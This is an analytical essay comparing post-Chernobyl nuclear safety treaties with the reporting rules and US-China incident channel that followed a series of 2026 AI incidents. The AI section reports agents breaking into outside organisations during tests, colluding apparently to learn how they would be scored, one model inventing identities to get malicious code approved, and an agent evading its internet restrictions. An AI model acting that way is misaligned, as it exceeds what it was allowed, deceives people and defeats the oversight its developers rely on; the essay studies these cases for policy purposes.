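The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their tenth review meeting in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026, while the war continued. Most of the meeting was routine work, which is easy to overlook when judging the treaty by its scandals.

Switzerland, for example, took part in the review without a crisis forcing it to. Its national report was due by 1 September 2025 and its answers to other countries' questions by 16 March. The reviewers commended Switzerland in four areas and identified one challenge, having enough experts in the long run (ENSI, 2026). Lithuania also reported, for the first time as a country with no operating nuclear installations, according to VATESI's *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It had closed its two RBMKs as a condition of joining the European Union, but kept reporting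 on them until it had removed the fuel.

The figures for the whole meeting are in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026):

| Obligation or activity | Result |
|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Submitted no national report | 13 |
| Submitted the report late | 11, including China |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions submitted | 5,481 |
| Questions answered on time | 5,246 |
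| Questions never answered | 79 |

None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less than the lateness of China, which is building more reactors than any other country. Countries with reactors answer one another's questions year after year, and over 95 per cent of the answers arrived on time. These figures don't measure whether the questions were hard or whether anyone changed a plant because of them. The parties noticed that some groups had marked more generously than others.

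They also reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration, and the summary says that the national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with it. Each country wrote its own report, as Japan had in 2010.

The main text of the summary's section on country reviews covers Zaporizhzhia in one sentence, which records that "one Contracting Party" could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. The sentence names neither Ukraine nor Russia. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed the Russian invasion for preventing Ukraine from exercising regulatory control. The summary, however, needed consensus, and Russia was taking part. Grossi had asked delegates at the start to keep geopolitical matters out of a technical meeting. Doing so probably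 saved the summary, and it kept Russia answering questions about its own reactors, but it also meant that the summary described the gravest safety problem at any plant in Europe without saying who was responsible. The parties will meet again in April 2029.

### The anniversary assessments

Writers who looked back in 2026 gave the system credit. Hinderstein cites two achievements, Russia's refit of the seven RBMKs that still run and the founding of WANO by plant operators to review one another's work. She sees both as signs of a move towards openness and continuous improvement. Newer reactor designs also use gravity and natural circulation to cool the fuel, so they depend less on what operators do in the first hours of an accident. Liberatore gives more weight to the treaties, because the IAEA's alert system is based on them and worked on the first day at Fukushima.

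The record best supports the engineering claim, since the changes to the RBMK corrected known faults and no RBMK has exploded since. The contribution of peer review is harder to measure. Severe accidents are so rare that having only one on the scale of Fukushima in forty years could reflect better practice or luck, and Hibbs concedes that the success of the Convention on Nuclear Safety "can't really be quantified". The treaties worked best where a government already wanted to be open, as Japan mostly did, and they had little influence on Russia in 2017 and 2019.

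Neither writer thinks the gains are secure. Liberatore fears a regression and cites the attacks on nuclear sites in Ukraine and Iran. Hinderstein finds the same overconfidence behind Fukushima as behind Chernobyl. She also criticises the Trump administration for trying to weaken American nuclear regulation to build reactors faster. If she is right, the next test of the rules may involve the United States, whose regulator and operators supplied the model for much of the world's peer review.

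## Why cooperation stopped where it did

Forty years after Chernobyl, the rules that followed it still deal with warning, aid, reporting and review. None of the safety treaties limits how many reactors or weapons a state may build, or lets foreigners close a dangerous plant. Several possible reasons for this can be tested against the negotiating record of 1986 and later events.

### A narrow problem and a short deadline

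The lack of a duty to warn explains the subject of the Notification Convention well but its limits poorly. Sweden lost a day because Moscow had no duty to warn it, so governments created one. But there was also no duty to warn of accidents with nuclear weapons, and the negotiators knew it. On the Italian expert's reading, the experts narrowed the problem themselves. When some of them objected that the IAEA's Board had not asked for a broader duty, he replied, according to the IAEA record, that the Board's decisions, taken in response to public alarm, were hardly a precise mandate. He added that the Board had mentioned possible effects across borders without requiring them to be significant.

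Haste is another possible explanation, because the experts had four weeks and so relied on existing text. Chile's expert said that the final treaties were more comprehensive than the IAEA staff's first drafts. But Argentina's expert complained that the Notification Convention did not reflect all the recommendations in the 1985 guidelines, and wanted further work on the chapters about reportable events and joint planning. Soviet and American specialists had helped to write those chapters, so a lack of ready wording cannot explain the omissions.

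Haste also does not easily explain the failure of a small proposal from Iran. Article 9 allows states to consider making further arrangements with one another, and Iran wanted to mention that these could include "advance emergency response planning". The addition would have imposed no obligations. When some experts objected to the word "emergency", Iran offered to delete it. The American expert still opposed the proposal, telling the meeting that the convention was fully adequate and needed no additional arrangements, and Iran withdrew the proposal.

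Later negotiations had more time but did not produce deeper commitments. The experts who drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety met seven times over almost two years and left out binding technical standards. Switzerland's amendment failed fourteen months after it was proposed. The short deadline of 1986 probably explains some of the vague wording, but it does not explain which proposals failed.

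### Sovereignty, secrecy and consensus

Many of the proposals that failed would have let outsiders judge a government's conduct on its own territory or learn about its weapons. Disagreement extended even to wording without legal force. West Germany wanted the preambles to declare that every state was responsible for protecting the public and the environment from its nuclear activities, but the experts did not agree. Instead, both preambles, drafted less than four months after the explosion, make the surprising claim that states had taken, and were still taking, thorough steps to keep nuclear activities safe.

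The experts adopted the treaties by consensus, which helped the governments that wanted the treaties to do less. Spain repeatedly said it would stay out of the Notification Convention unless other states accepted its proposals on weapons accidents, but it gave way. The United States could hold out longer because a treaty without either superpower would have been worth far less to everyone else.

Treaties without inspections are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. It sorted them into those in which an independent body checks what states do, those in which states report on themselves, those in which states only consult one another, and those with no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The count gives a minor agreement the same weight as a major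 disarmament treaty, and some agreements may leave little to inspect, so it is a poor measure of how well arms control has worked. But it suggests that the lack of inspections in the 1986 treaties needs no explanation specific to nuclear power.

Governments were also willing to compromise on sovereignty. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections of military exercises the month it signed the Vienna treaties, and both superpowers agreed to report accidents at military reactors. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They attribute such agreements to mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, but they also write that the most durable ones arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of detecting it. The second explanation fits the late 1980s better, because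 governments that trust each other have less need of inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union each opened their missile bases in order to inspect the other's, but the United States was unwilling to give others power over its reactors in exchange for power over theirs. It resisted compulsory standards in the early 1990s and again after Fukushima.

### Protecting nuclear power

The IAEA had a mandate to promote nuclear energy, and many of the governments represented in Vienna had reactors or wanted them. Indonesia's expert hoped the treaties would restore public confidence and encourage governments to develop their nuclear programmes. Chile's expert wanted the agency to take the lead in teaching the public about the "true benefits and risks" of nuclear energy. Nobody at the final meeting proposed limits on building reactors.

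An interest in nuclear power helps explain why restraint in building reactors never reached the agenda. It explains much less about why the duty to warn was so narrow, because some supporters of nuclear power wanted a broader one. Italy and Switzerland both had nuclear power stations, and experts from both countries thought openness would make it easier to keep public support. Italy's expert thought his country could not go on developing nuclear power without that support, and he refused to join the consensus on Article 1 because it required too little. The Swiss expert argued that earlier notice would help governments counter speculative press reports. He thought it would even benefit the country where the accident happened, by helping it protect its tourist trade and other businesses.

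### A Soviet accident

Other governments could also blame the accident on Soviet design and secrecy, and conclude that they had no need to restrain themselves. Part of this view had a good technical basis, since in most Western reactors the chain reaction did not speed up when the cooling water boiled. American policy also fits this view, since the government shut the N Reactor at Hanford, which resembled an RBMK, for safety work but let ordinary power reactors keep running. Italy's decision to abandon nuclear power fits less well, because its reactors were of Western design.

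Nobody could blame the Soviet system for the 2011 Fukushima accident, because the reactors were of American design and Japan was a rich democracy. Several countries decided to give up nuclear power, but governments still rejected compulsory international reviews in 2011 and the Swiss amendment in 2015. Blaming the Soviet Union therefore helps explain why so few Western countries changed course in 1986, but not why international rules stayed weak after 2011.

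States' use of consensus to defend their sovereignty explains more of these limits than any other single cause. It accounts for failures in 1986, 1994 and 2015, although the accidents, the deadlines and the governments in the lead differed.

### Agreements that rivals could keep

A defender of the 1986 treaties could argue that rivals were able to keep only narrow agreements, and that later agreements built on these. Van Gorkom, who chaired the drafting, called the treaties "but a first step". India's expert complained of "congenital defects" that would let some countries do as they liked while the rest accepted a new discipline, but he did not block the treaties.

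The drafters had some grounds for not insisting that the treaty cover weapons accidents. If they had insisted, the United States might have stayed out, and the Soviet Union would then have had less reason to join. Sweden would have gained little from a broader treaty that the Soviet Union had not joined. Governments later adopted treaties on plant safety and radioactive waste, and the IAEA's alert system worked on the first day of the Fukushima accident.

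Later cooperation extended to new subjects, such as waste, but hardly strengthened the duty to warn. Switzerland, Canada, Portugal and Austria all asked for a clearer meaning of "radiological safety significance", the condition on which the duty depends, and Van Gorkom listed standard terminology as a high priority. The term was still undefined when ruthenium spread over Europe in 2017, so Russia could have argued that the release fell below the threshold. The parties have never amended the convention, although Article 14 allows two thirds of them to adopt an amendment, which takes effect for those that accept it once three have done so.

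### When restraint pays

A simple game helps separate the effects of a warning treaty from the conditions for restraint. Two rival states each choose to race or hold back. Racing could mean building weapons as fast as possible, with thin safety margins. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

Racing also risks an accident that harms both sides. Let d be the expected harm from one state's racing, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do to each side. Every racer imposes d on itself and on its rival, so if both race, each loses 2d. One state's results are then:

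| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −d |
| State races | 4 − d | 2 − 2d |

If the rival holds back, the state does better by racing when 4 − d > 3, which means d is below 1. If the rival races, the state does better by racing when 2 − 2d > −d, which means d is below 2. These thresholds divide the values of d into three ranges.

When d is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If d is 0.5, a state that races gets 3.5 instead of 3 when its rival holds back, and 1 instead of −0.5 when its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

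When d is between 1 and 2, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. At d = 1.5, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 by also holding back and 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race can therefore both last.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects to gain d − 2 + p by holding back instead of racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 2 − d. It must be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back when d = 1.5, and more than 80 per cent sure when d = 1.2.

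When d is above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. At d = 2.5, for example, a state whose rival races gets −2.5 by holding back and −3 by racing too.

A larger prize can undo this. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 4, perhaps because a new weapon could give a decisive lead. At d = 1.5, racing against a restrained rival now brings 3.5, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −1 against −1.5. The prisoner's dilemma returns, and both sides race and end up with −1. The assurance range disappears because racing is better at every d below 2, however confident each side is that the other will show restraint.

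A duty to warn does not directly reward a state for holding back or penalize it for racing. It may build confidence if each side sees the other give honest notice when silence would have been easier. This could raise p, but a higher p helps only in the assurance range. Prompt warnings could even work slightly against restraint, because a neighbour with time to protect its people suffers less harm, and a lower d makes racing more attractive.

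An accident does not change the underlying risks either. The Chernobyl reactor was as dangerous the day before it exploded as on the night operators prepared the test, and so were the missiles in their silos. An accident affects restraint only by changing what governments believe about d or the prize. Gorbachev's doubts about the value of nuclear superiority, for instance, would lower the prize.

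A government's willingness to hold back also depends on whose racing it thinks is dangerous. A rival's racing harms a state whether or not that state races too, so this harm gives the state no reason to choose restraint over racing. A Western government that learned only that Soviet reactors were dangerous therefore had good reason to want Soviet restraint but no new reason to restrain itself.

Learning by one side is often not enough. If one government puts the harm, d, at 1.5 and the other puts it at 0.5, the second will race, and the first will race too if it expects this. The first would hold back alone only if it put d above 2.

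### Limits of the model

The game-theory model fits nuclear weapons better than power stations. France loses little when Germany builds a reactor. In 1986 many governments would have preferred everyone building reactors to nobody building them, so the model's payoff of 3 for mutual restraint is too high for them.

The numbers are also invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. Real rivals meet repeatedly, so they can threaten to race later if the other side cheats, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. Ministries within a government disagree about the risk, and each may gain from racing even when the country does not.

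The model's most serious omission for Chernobyl is that a state can make racing safer. The Soviet Union, for example, lowered d by refitting its RBMKs, without giving up any reactors. Such repairs save lives, but they can also keep the expected harm too low to make restraint worthwhile.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, a year after the Vienna treaties, governments did accept limits on a profitable activity. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 50 per cent by 1998 (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out several CFCs entirely.

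This agreement also followed a shock. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The Vienna Convention of the same year was a modest first step, which set no limits on CFCs but provided the legal framework for the protocol, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The ozone case therefore supports the view that a weak agreement can lead to a strong one.

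But the payoffs were unusually favourable. Sunstein reproduces American government estimates of what the protocol would do for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States acts alone | All countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Sunstein concludes that protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because cutting its own emissions was its best choice whatever other countries did. The estimates depend on forecasts of cancer deaths up to 2165 and give heavy weight to the distant future, but the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so even large errors would not have reversed the result. The United States still needed the Montreal Protocol for the longer term. Officials expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls,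 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the protocol.

Britain, France and Italy urged caution, and Britain wanted to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC producer. American industry changed sides first. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, supported an international limit after companies had made progress on substitutes. It also wanted wide participation so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw a market for substitutes too.

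The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years and access to a fund that started with $400 million. It also included trade sanctions. Such penalties reduce the payoff from racing alone. If they cut it from 4 to 3.5 in the game, the assurance range starts at d = 0.5 instead of 1.

Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, warns against explaining the agreement by a single cause, whether one company's pursuit of profit or a consensus among scientists. His warning also applies to cost-benefit analysis. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration, but American consumers had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half in the 1970s, long before that study.

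Several of these conditions were missing after Chernobyl. CFCs do the same damage whichever country releases them, so no government could blame the problem on another country's bad design. The United States had accounted for nearly half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, so it had a clear reason to examine its own conduct. Above all, companies could sell substitutes at a modest cost. But a country that closed its reactors had to replace a large supply of electricity, which Ukraine could not afford to do in 1993.

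Some nuclear firms, such as the Russian vendors whose designs already had core catchers, might also have profited from stricter rules. But Russia's old RBMKs probably gave it a stronger reason to oppose the Swiss amendment.

### The hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it came close to war with the Soviet Union. Messages between the two countries' leaders sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, at first a teleprinter link. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

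The hotline was as procedural as the Notification Convention. The test ban required more of the superpowers, because both had tested heavily in the atmosphere in 1962. The missile crisis was one cause of the ban, but talks had begun in 1958, amid public alarm about fallout in milk and other food. They had stalled partly because Washington wanted inspections on Soviet territory to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and Moscow would accept only a few. In July 1963 negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, and reached agreement in less than two weeks. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept a partial agreement whose subject and main difficulties they already knew.

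Kennedy and Khrushchev had each taken risks that brought their countries closer to war, so both had reason to reconsider their behaviour. Only one government had caused the Chernobyl disaster. The test ban also needed agreement among just three governments at first, while 62 states sent experts to Vienna in 1986. Each superpower could detect most prohibited tests from outside the other's territory. Foreign laboratories could detect a release from a Soviet reactor but could not check its control rods before an accident.

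The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left the weapons programmes largely intact. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The American stockpile grew until 1967 and the Soviet one until 1986. France and China refused to sign, and both carried out atmospheric tests later in the 1960s.

Underground testing made it easier for governments to accept the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, much as substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs. In both cases, governments could stop the most harmful practice and keep most of its benefits. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government could similarly refit its RBMK reactors and keep using them, but it did not need a treaty to do so.

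## The AI incidents of 2026 and the agreements that followed

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that systems they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of these systems were agents, programs built on an AI model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. There were no known deaths or injuries, but one case crossed a national border. By the end of September the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or enters computer systems without authorisation, but governments have not agreed on a definition.

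### Break-ins during tests

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, much as Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced the accident.

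METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them. If METR is right, no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, but a victim could hardly have guessed this from the break-in alone.

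Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it more than three months after it happened. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes another episode, which came to light in August, in which an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Meta and Google disclosed similar cases.

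### The Australian Medicare files

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and on 10 September told the Australian government, which had not detected the intrusion.

At least ten weeks passed between the event and the notice. Most of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI knew, so a duty to warn could not have shortened that part of the delay. But OpenAI then took at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, to tell the Australian government that its agent had opened government files. A company needs some time to find out what an agent did, but it can send a short warning first and add details later. Until OpenAI gave notice, Australian officials could not check which files the agent had seen or whether others could get in the same way.

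The case would have been more dangerous between rivals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### Pauses and a voluntary accord

The companies acted before any government made them. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

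On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised another pause, covering all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

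The companies lost time in a very competitive market by pausing, so these pauses were more than gestures. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and none gave up building more capable models. They drew mostly procedural lessons and used the time to improve their controls. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, mentioned that his company had delayed a model but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

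Other executives wanted more. On 9 September, the day before it told Australia about the Medicare files, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies and governments must control the pace of development. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, he thought regulation would require American cooperation with China, but that China should also be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether such cooperation would leave their country permanently behind.

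On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor may find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore, but the accord is no substitute for a legal duty to report incidents, and it leaves the pace of development to the companies.

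### Laws on reporting incidents

Some governments already required companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act tells developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
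- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has declined to. The Act also sets reporting duties for other AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

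California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also meets the definition, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

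The differences between these deadlines would have mattered in the Medicare case. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI's notice to Australia on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. Under a five-day or 72-hour limit, it would have been late even if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 31 August.

None of these laws clearly required a notice to Australia. Companies report to an EU office or an American state, and the laws do not require the recipient to forward the reports to a foreign government. California's definition probably did not cover the case, since the agent injured nobody. The EU's reporting duty applies to models that a company has put on the European market, so it may not cover an accident with an unreleased model. Yet the companies' disclosures suggest that many incidents happen during testing and training.

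### Two texts from one summit

Before the summer's incidents, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. After Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the subject (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). He was worried about who might obtain the models, not about agents acting without orders. The last official talks had taken place in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

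The AI incidents of 2026 probably helped put an incident channel on the agenda of the US-China dialogue, though they did not start the dialogue itself. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that at talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent concentrated on the channel at those meetings.

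The White House then published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's cabinet, the State Council, published the Chinese account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
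| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The two texts are so close that negotiators had probably settled the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes the technology sound fake. According to the American version of the outcomes, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own.

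Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people in almost every field, so a government that wanted to avoid giving notice could argue that an accident with an ordinary agent was not an "SI incident". The argument would be weak because Trump plainly uses the term for all AI, and a definition in a later text could rule it out.

The accounts also differ on military matters. According to the Chinese release, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American list in Tulsa Today does not include the memorandum, but it does include Trump's call for nuclear arms talks with Russia and China, which is missing from Xinhua's summary.

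### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

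The American proposal of September would have limited alerts to threats to national security. A government would probably send an alert about an agent in a power grid, but it might not send one about an agent that had opened health records. With a low threshold, however, officials who receive a notice about every minor intrusion may stop reading the notices carefully.

Another difficulty is that governments can share only what they know, and it was OpenAI that found the Medicare intrusion. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers and the company waited weeks to report it, the US government would have nothing to share. If Chinese officials found the agent first and called Washington, American officials would need to find out quickly which company was running it. The channel will therefore depend on domestic reporting rules and on officials' access to the companies'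 engineers.

The choice of officials will affect how quickly this can happen. Treasury Secretary Bessent's leading role suggests that Washington regards the talks as part of its wider bargaining with China. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led an earlier round of AI talks, with support from the science ministry and the internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Diplomats can deliver a warning and calm a dispute, but they would need technical staff to explain what an AI agent was doing.

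### Refusals in both capitals

Neither government agreed to limit the development of AI. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead over China was a year or more and did not want to share technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

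Both governments had at first treated calls for limits as a trick by the other side. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called fears about human survival a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Chinese leaders later became keener on cooperation, but Xi spoke of guarding against misuse rather than slowing down. Both governments could accept a warning channel because it did not require either to trust the other to show restraint.

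### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the planned dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. He also wanted Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

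Exchanging test methods would go beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. It would also be delicate, because a good test of a model's hacking ability can reveal how to improve that ability. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, covered the same speech for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. They reported the friendship between the leaders and the dialogue, which Bessent said the countries were still establishing, but left out his warning about illusions.

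Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in foreign data centres. Trump then travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November. There he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, but also said "we have to watch it". Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

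Trump and Xi met separately on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In the first, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would require a person to take part when software chooses a single target. In the second, "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which would allow software to choose targets throughout an operation that a general had ordered.

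The Chinese account was vaguer and did not mention military decisions. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This fits either of Bessent's versions. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contained the understanding, so officers in either country have no agreed wording to turn into orders.

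That day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Governments had used that sentence since Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985. They have no such familiar wording for military AI and may not yet know which decisions they want to reserve for people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that nobody had worked out enough concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war. He expected deadly mistakes to recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

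On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, but found no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same press conference Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted there, concluded that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That aim is consistent with an incident channel and shared testing methods, but it gives China little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings had told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

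## What the nuclear case suggests for a serious AI accident

The AI incidents of 2026 caused no known deaths, so governments have not yet had to respond to an AI accident as grave as Chernobyl. The nuclear record suggests that such an accident would make rival governments see a danger they share. They would probably turn first to warning and helping one another, because that lets each of them keep what it is building. Limits on AI development would require governments to change what they want, and an accident alone seldom makes them do so. On this reasoning, a serious AI accident is more likely to lead to a channel for reporting incidents than to a slowdown.

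Part of this has already happened without a grave accident. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The next accident would show whether the two governments turn a loosely worded promise into a firm duty, and whether they go further. But the argument rests on a few accidents in one industry, and AI differs from nuclear power in ways that could strengthen or weaken it.

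### Would rivals see the same danger?

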